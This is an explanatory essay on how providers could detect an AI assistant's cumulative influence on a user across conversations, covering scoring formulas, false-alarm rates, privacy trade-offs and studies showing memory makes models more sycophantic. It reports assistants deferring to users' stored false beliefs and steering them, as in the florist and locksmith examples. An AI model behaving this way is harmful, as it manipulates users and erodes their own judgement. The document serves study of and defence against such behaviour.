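A provider with a user's history can compare his recent conversations with his earlier ones. Sehgal and colleagues also gave their participants a standard questionnaire about depressive symptoms. The 195 who reached its threshold for moderate symptoms had 14.2% of their conversations between 11 p.m. and 5 a.m., compared with 9.7% for the others. This difference reveals little about any one person, because a night porter might have half his conversations during those hours and be well. A rise in the locksmith's own share from 5% to 40% in two months would tell the provider more, though he may just have started taking emergency call-outs.

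Comparing a user's conversations over time works best with a fixed baseline, as it does within a single conversation. Suppose a user has 4 conversations about his family in the first month and one more each month after that, so that a year later he has 16 in a month. A program that compares each month with the average of the previous three will always find an excess of 2, because the average rises too. Compared with his first three months, which averaged 5, the excess is 11. But a fixed baseline goes out of date when a user's life changes, and a new user doesn't have one.

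A user's history also records when they returned, so a program can count their visits without reading any text. Some of the people whose logs Moore and colleagues studied exchanged tens of thousands of messages in hundreds of conversations within months. Frequent use alone proves little, so a provider would also want to know what people keep returning to.

Sehgal and colleagues found that, among people with at least six active months, those with more depressive symptoms had more months in which over 5% of their conversations concerned mental health. These people also had more months with many conversations about loneliness or problems with other people. Finding the locksmith's pattern would take a finer measure, since a topic such as "family" covers both a quarrel and a birthday. A model could summarise each conversation in a line, then check whether a new one concerns the same dispute as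 an earlier one and whether anything has happened in between. This would distinguish fourteen conversations about a court case that is moving along from fourteen about a message he hasn't answered.

Finally, the harm itself may be split between conversations, as with the advice to wait. Sehgal and colleagues found that people with more symptoms sought support in 11.3% of the conversations checked for support-seeking, compared with 5.3% for the others. Yet ChatGPT recommended professional help at nearly the same rate in both groups' conversations about health (16.9% and 16.0%). The researchers suggest that its replies may not depend on how often someone has come back for support. That is plausible, although people who have more such conversations will receive more recommendations in total. The labels came from GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model, and the researchers did not validate them.

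### Five steps from conversations to a score

User-level detection takes five steps:

1. The provider links each conversation to an account.
2. A program extracts signals from it, such as classifier scores, the subject and the time of day.
3. The provider stores the signals with a date.
4. A formula combines them into a score for the user.
5. The provider deletes them after a set period.

Conversations are easy to link when people log in, but more than one person may use the same account. If the locksmith shares his account with his wife, the history will contain both people's worries, and a change in it may only mean that she has started using the account more.

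In the second step, the provider has to choose whose messages to score. Akpinar and colleagues recommend scoring only the assistant's replies, which limits how much of the user's writing the provider has to process and focuses on behaviour the provider can change. This suits cumulative manipulation, since the influence comes from the assistant. But the assistant's replies can still be sensitive. Sehgal and colleagues found that ChatGPT's replies alone contained some information about whether the user had depressive symptoms.

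For each conversation, the provider could store a date, a label such as "advised waiting before replying to a relative", and a score. A thief would learn less from that entry than from the transcript, but a reviewer couldn't use it to check whether the label was right. Akpinar and colleagues recommend encrypting such results, restricting access to them and keeping them only as long as the monitoring requires.

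Weeks can pass between conversations, so it makes sense for a score to fade by the day and not by the reply. If conversation *i* has the score *s*ᵢ and took place *a*ᵢ days ago, the user's total could be

*U* = Σ *s*ᵢ × 0.5^(*a*ᵢ / 30)

so that each score loses half its weight every 30 days. If each of the locksmith's conversations scores 0.2, his total reaches 1.47 at the fourteenth. If he then stops asking about his daughter, it falls to 0.73 a month later.

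The deletion period limits what the formula can detect. If the provider deletes each entry after 30 days, only his latest six conversations count. His total then levels off at 0.92, so nine weeks of unanswered messages produce the same score as four.

Providers already classify whole accounts for other purposes. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* describes a system that estimates whether a user is under 18 from signals such as general topics, times of use and the age of the account. The prediction can change over time, which may move an account into a version of ChatGPT for teenagers. According to TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring*, the system has mistakenly put some adults in the teenage version. An adult can correct the error with a selfie or an identity document, and anyone can write to OpenAI to object to the use of their data. The locksmith could not correct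 a wrong manipulation score as easily, because no document proves that a decision was his own.

### OpenAI's safety summaries

A provider can also pass a note from one conversation to the next. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) describes "safety summaries", short, factual notes about earlier context that may matter in rare, high-risk situations. For example, a man might write that he wants his former business partner to suffer, then ask in a new conversation how to find out when someone will be home alone. The question is much more worrying to a reader who knows about the earlier message.

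A model trained for safety reasoning writes the summaries. OpenAI keeps them for a limited but unspecified time and uses them only when relevant to a serious safety concern. They are separate from the memory ChatGPT uses to personalise replies. Psychiatrists and psychologists advised the company on when to create a summary, how much earlier context to consider and for how long.

OpenAI tested the changes on difficult simulated cases and measured how often the model gave the intended safe response. The tests across several conversations used GPT-5.5 Instant, which was ChatGPT's default model at the time.

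| Type of danger | Improvement within one long conversation | Improvement across conversations (GPT-5.5 Instant) |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 50% | 39% |
| Harm to others | 16% | 52% |

The size of these improvements is unclear without the starting rates. If 52% is a relative increase, safe responses could have risen from 20% to about 30% of cases, or from 50% to 76%. OpenAI changed the model's training at the same time, so the summaries may not account for all of the gain.

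In more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries averaged 4.93 out of 5 for safety relevance and 4.34 for factuality. A factual mistake in a summary can affect replies in later conversations, and the 4.34 average could come from many small inaccuracies or a few badly wrong summaries. OpenAI found no meaningful preference between everyday replies written with and without the summaries, which suggests that the summaries seldom make those replies worse.

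The summaries cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others, which are acute dangers arising from a user's situation or intentions, but not manipulation by the assistant. The locksmith is in no danger and threatens nobody, so his fourteen conversations would not warrant a summary. OpenAI says it may extend the method to biology or cybersecurity, where the concern is again what a user might do.

Still, the summaries show that a provider can carry a narrow piece of information between conversations in a widely used product. A similar note could record the assistant's own conduct, such as "In five earlier conversations, advised the user to wait before replying to his daughter." Nobody has published a test of such notes.

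### Rates per user and per message

The apparent size of a problem depends on whether a provider counts users or messages. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives both figures for three kinds of warning sign:

| Possible sign | Users active in a given week | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
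| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

For suicide, the figure for users includes only explicit signs, while the figure for messages also includes implicit ones.

The rate of heightened attachment is five times as high among users as among messages. If every user sent the same number of messages, about a fifth of an attached user's messages would show the attachment (0.03 / 0.15 = 0.2). If attached users sent four times as many messages as the average user, only about a twentieth would, and a reviewer who read one random message from such a user would miss the attachment 19 times out of 20.

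A small percentage of users can also be a large number of people. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* put ChatGPT's audience at more than 800 million people a week, so 0.15% was about 1.2 million. In early research on emotional use of ChatGPT, the MIT Media Lab noted that such use was limited to a small group and might not show up in averages for the whole platform.

The share of users affected also depends on the period measured. If the same 0.15% of weekly users show heightened attachment every week, the yearly share is also roughly 0.15%. If different people show it each week, the yearly share could be as high as 7.8% (52 × 0.15%). The first case would suggest that a small group has a lasting problem, and the second that many users go through a passing phase. A provider can't tell which is happening without linking each user's conversations from week to week.

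These figures describe attachment, and OpenAI did not measure whether ChatGPT manipulated anyone into it. OpenAI also warns that for events this rare, small differences in measurement can change the estimates considerably.

### How false alarms add up

If a classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless messages and its mistakes are independent, the probability that it flags a harmless user at least once in *n* messages is 1 − 0.999ⁿ.

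| Messages | Harmless users flagged at least once |
|---|---|
| 100 | 10% |
| 500 | 39% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 5,000 | 99% |

A user with 244 conversations, the average that Sehgal and colleagues found, would nearly reach five hundred messages by exchanging just two in each. A rule that flags anyone with a single flagged message would therefore mostly find people who use the assistant a lot.

Requiring three flags would reduce the 39% to 1.4% only if mistakes were independent. They probably cluster, for instance because the classifier misclassifies the locksmith's dry writing every time. Suppose the false alarms come in runs of five, with the same overall rate of 0.1%. Only about 10% of harmless users would then get any false alarm in 500 messages, but nearly all of those would get at least five, so requiring three flags would hardly help.

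A provider could instead build a detector that judges the whole history. Suppose 0.15% of users have the problem, the same share as for heightened attachment, and the detector catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. Among a million users:

| | Users | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| With the problem | 1,500 | 1,350 |
| Without it | 998,500 | 9,985 |

Only 1,350 of the 11,335 flagged users, or about 12%, are true cases. To make half the flags correct, the provider would have to reduce the false-alarm rate from 1% to about 0.14%. The single-flag rule has a 39% false-alarm rate, so even if it also caught 90% of true cases, only about one in 290 flagged users would be a true case. OpenAI makes the same point with the example of a disease that affects one person in 10,000, for which even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

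Both the 90% and the 1% are probably optimistic. Sehgal and colleagues trained a simple model to predict from people's histories whether they had at least moderate depressive symptoms. Its best AUROC was 0.591, where 0.5 is chance. It flagged 48.7% of the people with such symptoms, and 34.1% of its flags were correct, which means it also flagged about 32% of the people without them. If it had flagged everyone, 25% of its flags would have been correct, since that was the share of participants with such symptoms.

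That model counted categories of words in users' messages, such as pronouns and words for anxiety. A current language model reading the full histories might do much better. But depressive symptoms are in one respect easier to predict than cumulative manipulation, because researchers can ask people about them in a questionnaire. Sehgal and colleagues concluded that prediction this weak cannot justify screening private histories without telling users.

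How much a 12% success rate matters depends on what happens after the 88% of flags that are wrong. A wrong flag does little harm if it only prompts the assistant to ask the locksmith whether he has answered his daughter yet, but it does more if it leads a stranger to read his conversations.

### The privacy dispute

The locksmith may have opened new conversations because he wanted to start afresh. A provider that links those conversations to protect him also creates a record of his family quarrel, his sleeping hours and perhaps his mental health. Most of the people the provider flags will have no problem, but it will hold a record suggesting that they do.

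Consent is the first difficulty. *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, 2026) sets out what four Canadian regulators found when they examined how OpenAI had used personal data to train GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The regulators accepted that using people's chats to improve the models served a legitimate purpose. However, three of the four found that OpenAI should have obtained express consent, because the chats could contain sensitive information and users would not reasonably have expected this use.

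The investigation was about training, so it does not settle whether safety monitoring needs express consent. The argument about expectations might still apply. People probably expect a provider to look for threats of violence, but few would expect it to keep a running score of how an assistant has influenced them.

Consent also creates a practical problem, because the people an assistant has influenced most may be the least willing to let anyone check. OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT* explains that turning off memory doesn't disable safety features that use limited context in rare, high-risk situations. According to *Memory in ChatGPT*, these features may also use this context in temporary chats, which otherwise leave no trace in memory. An exception to users' memory settings is fairly easy to defend for rare emergencies, but it would be harder to justify for slow influence, because the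 provider would have to monitor a great many people for months.

Retention is another difficulty, since others can demand whatever data a provider keeps. OpenAI normally removes a deleted chat from the user's account at once and schedules it for permanent deletion. But in a dispute with the *New York Times*, a court ordered OpenAI to retain data, and the company complied while challenging the order. A similar order could prevent a provider from keeping a promise to delete a user's score after 30 days. The Canadian regulators also found that OpenAI had released its models before finalizing a policy on retaining and deleting personal information.

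Two questions about access are who at the company can read the record and whether the user can see and correct it. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'* (2026) reports that outside contractors review anonymised chats to evaluate models, and that OpenAI acknowledges some sensitive information may remain visible. OpenAI's help pages tell users how to review and correct memories but describe no similar control for safety summaries. The Canadian regulators found that the data people could export from their accounts was hard to read and sometimes incomplete.

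But users lose protection when nobody links their conversations. Without linking, a provider can't notice that the same advice has left a daughter waiting for nine weeks, or find out how common such patterns are. Sharma and colleagues examined only single transcripts for privacy reasons, so they could not follow anyone's reliance over time. If the company already stores all fourteen of the locksmith's conversations, he gains little privacy when it declines to look at the part that might help him.

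That argument is strongest when the record describes the assistant's behaviour, expires soon and is visible to the user. It is much weaker when the record is a hidden estimate of the user's mental health. Sehgal and colleagues suggest a gentler approach, in which the assistant offers people an optional summary of themes they keep returning to. The locksmith could then read that he had asked about his daughter's messages fourteen times, and he would be better able than any classifier to interpret that.

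### Analysis without reading a person's chats

A provider can avoid some of this conflict by running the detector where the conversations are stored and sharing only the result. For example, the locksmith's phone could count his conversations about the same quarrel and show the count only to him.

OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a system of this kind for business customers, called Private Safety Processing. Under zero data retention, OpenAI keeps neither the customer's prompts nor the model's replies. Earlier safety systems that kept this promise could evaluate only one interaction at a time. The new system looks for patterns across related interactions. The content stays either on the customer's infrastructure or on OpenAI's, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds. When the system finds a risk, OpenAI receives the type of activity and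 its severity but no text. The customer gets the full alert and can choose to share more, for example to appeal.

OpenAI announced the system in August 2026, while early customers were testing it. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasts it with Anthropic's policy of keeping data for 30 days when business customers use Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Both companies had to decide how to check related interactions in powerful models, and they reached different conclusions about whether this requires keeping the data.

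The system looks for misuse and for AI agents that exceed their authority, not for manipulation of the user. Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic’s Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative* adds that it excludes the consumer versions of ChatGPT, which the locksmith would be using. If 88% of flags are wrong and nobody at the company can read the conversations, only the user can tell which flags are right. That would matter more for manipulation than for hacking, because a manipulated user may be the person least able to recognise the pattern.

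A provider that only wants to know how often a pattern occurs can use aggregate analysis. Anthropic's Clio has a language model summarise conversations, groups similar summaries and reports on the groups. *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (2026) describes an attack on this method in which someone inserts conversations written to make details of another user's conversation leak into the results.

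Simple precautions prevent some leaks. *CanaryBench* (Mehta, 2026) planted secret strings in 60% of 3,000 synthetic conversations and checked whether they appeared word for word in the published summaries. Leaving out groups of fewer than 25 conversations and automatically removing identifying text eliminated these leaks. The test would not detect a summary that revealed a secret in different words.

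A stronger approach, differential privacy, adds random noise so that the published result would be almost equally likely with or without any one record. In its simplest form, for any result *r* and any two data sets *D* and *D*′ that differ by one record,

*P*(*r* | *D*) ≤ *e*^ε × *P*(*r* | *D*′)

where a smaller ε gives more privacy. *Urania* (2025) applies differential privacy to chatbot conversations. It groups them, drops groups that are too small and publishes summaries based only on noisy counts of keywords.

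*Urania* treats each conversation as a separate record, so its privacy guarantee weakens for people who have many. If ε is 0.1, adding or removing one conversation changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most about 1.1. For all 14 of the locksmith's conversations, the limit is *e*^1.4, or about 4. For a user with 244 conversations, it is about 40 billion, which guarantees effectively no protection. These are worst cases, and the real leak may be much smaller. *Urania* leaves protecting a user's whole history as an open problem. *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* explains that this is difficult partly because one person's conversations can affect both how the groups form and the statistics for several of them.

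People with the longest histories matter most for detecting cumulative manipulation and are also the hardest to protect. A provider could limit the analysis to ten conversations per user, but it would lose most of the evidence of how those people changed.

### Several accounts, other products and deleted chats

Even full access to one account can leave out much of what a person does with AI. In a letter to a Canadian minister, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, writes that in June 2025 the company banned the account of a person who later carried out the attack in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had a system for recognising banned users who opened new accounts, but it found this person's second account only after the police had released the person's name.

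The case concerns violence by a user, not influence by an assistant, but it shows how difficult linking accounts can be even when a company has a strong reason to do it. O'Leary promised better detection of people who return after a ban. Applying such methods to everyone would also identify people who opened a second account for ordinary reasons, such as keeping conversations about work separate from those about a divorce.

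A person may also use several companies' assistants. If the locksmith asks ChatGPT about his daughter on some evenings and Claude on others, each company has only part of the pattern unless they exchange records about him. The conversations a company lacks may also show that the user is recovering. Allan Brooks escaped his delusion partly by consulting Gemini, which would not have appeared in his ChatGPT history unless he mentioned it there. When a user stops asking about a subject, a provider can't tell whether he has recovered or moved to another app.

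Users may delete the most informative conversations. The locksmith might delete his angriest ones and keep those about invoices, making his remaining history look calm. Temporary chats stay out of the history, although OpenAI may keep them for up to 30 days for safety purposes.

The provider must decide whether to keep scores from conversations that a user has deleted. If it keeps them, it still holds a judgement of what the user wrote, but nobody can check that judgement against the deleted text. If it removes them, the user can lower their score at any time by clearing their history, including the morning after writing something they would rather forget.

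## What changes when the assistant remembers

In each of fourteen conversations, the assistant told the locksmith to wait, partly because it had no information about the other thirteen. Assistant memory, which stores information from earlier conversations and supplies it to the model in later ones, could have changed that. It could also have made things worse, for instance if it had stored "User prefers not to reply to his daughter" and the assistant had treated that as his settled wish.

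### From a remark to a fact in four steps

A florist asks an assistant to tidy up her price list. She mentions that her accountant wants her to turn the shop into a company, "probably for the fee". The assistant answers that there may be good tax reasons, and she writes, "Could be." In fact the accountant would charge nothing extra, and the change would save her money. A typical memory system then handles her remark in four steps:

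1. It extracts. A model reads the conversation and writes down what might be useful later, in this case "User's accountant recommends changes to earn fees." Her "probably", the assistant's answer and her "Could be" have all gone.
2. It stores the entry with others, such as the name of the shop and her dislike of carnations.
3. It retrieves. Two months later, she opens a new conversation and asks who could help with a letter from the tax office. A search for entries related to tax finds the one about the accountant.
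4. It inserts the entry into the prompt as background about the user, and the model replies, "Since your accountant tends to push paid extras, you could draft an answer with me first."

By now she has probably forgotten the remark, so the reply sounds like a second opinion. It also steers her away from the person best placed to help.

Some systems do not search the stored entries for relevant ones. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the simplest design, in which the application joins every stored entry *M* to the new question *q* and sends the model the prompt [*M* ‖ *q*]. The model therefore has little besides an entry's wording to show whether it is a fact, a guess or a joke.

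Real memory entries can be just as one-sided. *Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026) reports a simulated conversation in which a mother conceded that prompt nappy changes protect a baby's skin, but thought a short delay did no harm. The memory system kept only her view that waiting is fine if the baby seems comfortable. When the researchers asked a model what a parent in that situation should do, it switched from the right answer to the mother's.

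### How the main products differ

ChatGPT's first memory, launched in 2024, was a list of short notes. Users could ask it to save something, but it usually saved notes without being asked. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) found no direct request from the user behind 96% of entries, and the later *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) found none behind 95% of 7,051 updates. In June 2026, OpenAI's *Dreaming* announced a different design, in which a background process combines many conversations into a summary and keeps revising it. ChatGPT can also draw on files and connected apps such as Gmail.

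Claude saves memories as separate topics while the user is chatting. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, users can read, edit or delete each topic, and every project has its own memory. By default, Claude doesn't store sensitive subjects such as health, religion or politics. This default would keep some mistaken beliefs out of memory, but probably not the florist's, because Claude does store details about the people in a user's work and life.

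Google's assistant, Gemini, checks whether the user's instructions, past chats or connected Google apps would help with an answer. According to Android Authority, Gemini selects the most relevant emails, photos or searches because even a very large prompt can't hold everything. A mistaken belief from an email could therefore end up in a reply, even if the user never discussed that email with Gemini.

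Users can't always see what these systems have stored. *FORGETMENOT* (2026) audited five commercial assistants by giving them personal details and checking where those details turned up later. In one test, the share of details that ChatGPT had evidently stored was 34.9 percentage points higher than the share visible in its memory settings. For Claude, the gap was 3.6 points.

### Whether memory makes an assistant more agreeable

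*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence from real people's histories. In the study, 38 American students used a chatbot for two weeks, sending an average of 90 messages each. The researchers then asked five models for advice on ten quarrels, adapted from Reddit posts in which other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. The models answered with no history, with a student's full history, or with a short memory profile that a model had generated from that history. A reply counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the person had done anything wrong.

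| Model | Sycophantic replies with no history | Change with full history (points) | Change with memory profile (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | Not significant |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |

With a memory profile, Gemini sided with the person in roughly three quarters of its replies, up from under a third. This is odd, because the quarrels came from strangers on Reddit and the students' profiles contained nothing about these quarrels. One possible reason is that the profiles came with an instruction to personalise the reply, while the full histories did not. Adding any text at all may also explain some of the increase, since unrelated conversations between machines raised Gemini's rate by 9 points and Llama's by 15.

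GPT 5.1, the newest of the five, showed no significant change, so the effect is not inevitable.

Pulipaka and colleagues ran a narrower test of whether a model defers to a stored belief that bears directly on the question. They paired 200 neutral questions with sets of 4 to 16 invented memory entries, some of which recorded the user's opinions, identity or claimed expertise. Each of 18 models answered every question three times and failed a question if any of the three replies deferred to the stored belief.

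The median failure rate was 97.8%, and GPT-5.2 had the lowest, at 59%. These rates count a failure in any of three attempts, which makes them higher, but not by much for most models. With one reply per question, the median is about 87% and GPT-5.2's rate is 36%.

Two controls suggest that the entries caused most of the failures. Without memory, five models failed on about 30% of the questions on average. Even that may be too high, because the LLM judge still read the stored beliefs and could have mistaken a coincidence for deference. When the researchers replaced the entries for 50 questions with those of other invented users, failure rates fell from 59–100% to 6–42%.

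But the 97.8% figure doesn't estimate how often memory misleads ordinary users. To write the test, Pulipaka and colleagues ran a search program that kept changing the entries and questions to find combinations that made models fail. They kept the ones that also made models outside the search fail. This method is good for finding weaknesses but poor for measuring how common they are. The researchers think their sycophancy questions approximate the risk in real products, but that claim seems too strong given how they chose the questions.

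Besides sycophancy, a model can misuse memory by bringing up irrelevant personal details or being repetitive. *OP-Bench* (2026) tested 30 combinations of models and memory systems for all three problems and found that adding memory lowered their scores by 26% to 61%.

### How extraction loses the correction

A long conversation and a memory entry can both contain the florist's remark, but only the conversation contains the assistant's answer. Bensal and colleagues built a benchmark called MIST to find out how much this matters. They simulated a short conversation about each of 398 questions on science and medicine and 200 on everyday moral choices. In the main version, the user stated a misconception, the assistant politely corrected it, and the user usually held on to it.

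The researchers then asked a model the original question, giving it either the full conversation or the entries that one of three commercial memory systems (Mem0, MemOS and Zep) had extracted from it. They measured how often the model chose the user's wrong option on questions it had answered correctly with no history.

| What GPT-5.2 received | Science and medicine | Moral choices |
|---|---|---|
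| The full conversation | 1.1% | 5.7% |
| Entries from Zep | 3.7% | 18.1% |
| Entries from MemOS | 2.6% | 34.3% |
| Entries from Mem0 | 3.5% | 41.2% |

The other four models showed the same pattern on moral choices. Claude Sonnet 4.6 adopted the user's view in 1.6% of cases with the full conversation and 40.2% with Mem0. The effect was much smaller in science, perhaps because a model can be sure of a fact, such as which base adenine pairs with, whatever the user thinks. A stored moral belief can also look like a preference that the assistant should respect. The moral questions had answers that most people agreed on, but real users often ask about choices that are properly their own.

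Bensal and colleagues tested whether extraction was responsible by changing how the assistant behaved in the original conversation. With Mem0, the rate was similar whether the assistant had agreed with the user's moral view throughout (43.7%) or firmly disputed it (42.1%). Mem0 mostly saves what users say, so the disagreement never reached the later model. Zep also keeps some of what the assistant says, and its rate fell from 24.8% to 15.7% when the assistant had disputed the user's view.

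A retraction by the user made far more difference. When users admitted they had been wrong, Mem0's rate fell to 6.9%. So the florist might have prevented the later reply by writing, "You're right, that was unfair of me," though people don't usually talk to software that way.

The wording around the entries matters too. In another comparison, the researchers varied both the text they supplied and the prompt that introduced it. The table shows the results for moral choices.

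| Text supplied | With a minimal prompt | With a prompt for memories |
|---|---|---|
| Full conversation | 12.6% | 21.4% |
| Extracted entries | 27.7% | 31.2% |

Replacing the conversation with extracted entries raised sycophancy under both prompts, and presenting either the conversation or the entries as memories raised it further. This supports the suspicion that the instruction to personalise caused part of the increase in Jain and colleagues' study.

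Bensal and colleagues also tried three fixes for Mem0, which had a rate of 41.0% in this test. Warning that memories may contain opinions or misconceptions lowered the rate to 26.5%. Also including the assistant's messages in extraction lowered it to 20.3%, and replacing the entries with a short summary of both sides of the conversation lowered it to 12.8%. The last two fixes slightly improved scores on a separate test of factual recall, so a memory system can be useful without being this sycophantic.

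Neither repair is ready for a product. The second repair worked by labelling the assistant's messages as the user's, and the system sometimes recorded a misconception and its correction as one person's "conflicting views". The summaries had no way to reconcile new information with old, so they would probably get worse as the conversation history grew.

### Why the studies disagree

The full conversation did little harm in MIST, but Xiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *MemSyco-Bench* that it did quite a lot. They hid misleading cues in simulated conversations, such as a user's fondness for a city that is not the capital, and later asked neutral factual questions. The table shows how often two models followed the cues.

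| Model | No memory | Full dialogue | Seven memory systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 18.7% | 32.7% | 32.0% to 42.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 27.4% | 44.7% | 44.5% to 64.7% |

Here the old dialogue accounts for much of the increase, and the best memory systems did no worse than the dialogue itself.

Test design explains much of this. The main MIST conversations contain a correction, so a model that receives the whole conversation also receives the right answer. When Bensal and colleagues had the assistant agree with the user instead, the rate for full conversations on moral choices rose from 6.1% to 15.5%. Xiang and colleagues wrote their cues as ordinary details of the user's life, which give an assistant less to correct. A full history therefore protects against a false belief mainly when it includes a challenge to that belief. The models also differ, and Qwen3-8B is small.

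The two studies also seem to disagree about which step fails. Bensal and colleagues blame extraction, while Xiang and colleagues found that for three of the memory systems, about 61% of errors occurred after the system had retrieved the relevant memory. Both can be right, because the florist's entry can mislead the model even when the system retrieves it perfectly. But PersistBench involved no extraction and its models still failed, so better extraction would help but wouldn't solve the problem.

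Old information can also interfere with new information. Xiang and colleagues tested questions where a user's preference had changed since an earlier conversation. One memory system, A-Mem, supplied both the old and new preferences in 98.6% of cases, but Qwen3-8B answered only 24% of those correctly. If the florist makes peace with her accountant and the system adds an entry about it, the old entry may still affect the replies.

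Memory profiles did not make GPT-5.1 more sycophantic, but GPT-5.2 failed 59% of PersistBench. The difference probably comes from the questions. The students' profiles contained no opinions about the quarrels, while PersistBench's stored memories included the beliefs being tested. A model could avoid flattering a person it knows something about and still defer to a written record of that person's opinions.

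None of these experiments tested the memory that ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini uses. Jain and colleagues built their own profiles because companies don't offer their memory features through the programming interface. The effect in those products could be larger or smaller.

### From agreement to influence over months

The experiments show that models often agree more with a user when they have stored text about that user, especially text that records a relevant belief, but not that the user then becomes more certain, consults fewer people or relies more on the assistant. The longest real histories covered two weeks, and the students did not themselves ask for advice about the quarrels.

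It is reasonable to expect some effect, because memory can make one remark sound like several pieces of evidence. Say the florist is 50% sure that her accountant is after fees, and the assistant brings it up in four new conversations. If she treats each mention as new evidence and multiplies her odds by 1.5 each time, they rise from 1 to 1 to about 5 to 1 (1.5⁴), and she becomes 84% sure. All four mentions come from her own remark, so they should not have made her any surer. If she then repeats the belief more firmly, the system may extract it again without the "probably".

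Several things could break this loop. She might object the first time it comes up, and retractions worked well in MIST. The accountant might send her a lower bill than she expected. She might dislike having an old complaint quoted back at her and turn the memory off. Nobody has measured how often any of this happens, so memory's contribution to cumulative manipulation remains an inference from short tests.

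### What the transcript no longer shows

Without memory, an earlier conversation no longer influences the model once a new one starts, even if the user remembers it. A reviewer reading the new transcript can therefore see nearly everything from the user that shaped the replies. With memory, the florist's second conversation opens with a question about a tax letter, and the assistant criticises an accountant she hasn't mentioned in that conversation. A reviewer might reasonably conclude that the model invented the criticism.

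To judge that reply, the reviewer needs the exact memory entries the system inserted, so the provider has to save them with each reply. A copy of the current memory is not enough if a background process has rewritten it since. ChatGPT can show users the sources behind a personalised reply, but OpenAI warns that the list may not include everything that shaped the reply.

Deleting a chat can make the cause even harder to find, because in both ChatGPT and Claude, a memory entry from that chat can remain. The florist could delete the conversation about her price list, and with it the only record that she had said "probably", while the entry continued to affect new replies. A temporary chat may not help either, because in ChatGPT it can still use existing memories unless the user turns this off at the start.

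A provider can test whether memory changed a reply by generating the reply again without it. Replies vary, so the provider would need several with memory and several without. If the assistant recommends the accountant in nine out of ten replies without memory and two out of ten with it, the memory is almost certainly the cause. Removing entries one at a time would then show which one matters. With 40 entries and ten replies for each, that takes 400 replies. If a single entry is the cause, the provider can find it with fewer replies by removing half of the entries, checking whether the assistant goes back to recommending the accountant, and repeatedly halving the group that contains the entry. That takes at most six rounds, or 60 replies. The method works less well when several entries have the same effect, because removing any one of them changes little.

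It may be harder to find dangerous entries by reading only the entries themselves. Bensal and colleagues trained small classifiers to predict whether a model would abandon a correct answer, using the question, the stored entries or both. Most had an AUROC below 0.70, where 0.5 is chance. The classifiers used DistilBERT, a small model from 2019, so a current one might do better. But no classifier could tell from the entry alone whether an entry about the accountant will do harm, because it is harmless when she asks for a birthday message and harmful when the tax office writes to her.

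Safety tests without memory can therefore make an assistant look safer than it is. DelusionEval left memory out, as do most tests with simulated users. A provider that tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on MIST's moral questions using only full conversations would measure a rate of 1.6% and have no reason to look further. A sensible test would compare answers to the same questions with the product's memory on and off, using some histories in which the assistant corrected the user and others in which it agreed.

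### Using the memory as evidence

A memory store is also a short, dated record of what the system has concluded about a person, and a reviewer can read it much faster than two years of conversations. Some researchers are building tools for this. *MemAudit* (2026) assigns 31 preferences to each invented user and checks which preferences an auditor can recover from the memory. *MemoSync* (2026), made for programmers who work with coding agents, has a model judge whether each inserted memory entry shaped the reply, had no visible effect, didn't apply, or was one the agent failed to follow. For the florist's tax letter, the entry about the accountant should be labeled "shaped". That label is a model's opinion, though, and rerunning the reply without the entry would be a better test.

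Comparing old and new versions of the assistant's memory could reveal changes that no single conversation shows. In March, the version for the florist might list her accountant, a cousin who runs a café and a traders' association as people she asks for advice. If the September version omits the cousin and describes the association as "not helpful" and the accountant as after fees, the provider has a reason to find out where each change came from, though the florist may simply have had bad experiences with all three. The comparison requires dated versions, so a system that continually replaces its own summary would need to save the old ones.

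Memory can also bring back something the user has lost sight of. An entry could record that she wanted to understand her own accounts by the end of the year, or that the association gives free advice about tax letters. MIST suggests that such entries would have an effect, because models defer to true entries as well as to harmful false ones. When the system had stored a user's correct view on a moral question, models that had first answered wrongly switched to the right answer 72% to 87% of the time.

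Supplying as little memory as possible therefore has a drawback. Pulipaka and colleagues tried inserting only the entries that closely matched the question in meaning. At their strictest setting, failures on stored beliefs fell from 88% to 14%, but failures to use helpful memories rose from 20% to 97%. Such a filter would have hidden the remark about fees, and probably the traders' association with it.

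OpenAI judges ChatGPT's memory by whether it carries useful context forward, follows the user's preferences and stays up to date. Neowin's *OpenAI is rolling out a major upgrade to ChatGPT memory* reports that ChatGPT's score for following preferences rose from 55.3% in 2025 to 71.3% in 2026. The reply about the accountant would not lose marks on any of the three measures, because it used relevant context and fitted what the florist had said. Pulipaka and colleagues found only a weak link between using helpful memories well and deferring to stored beliefs, so an assistant with a better memory need not be more sycophantic, but a provider has to measure both to know whether it is.

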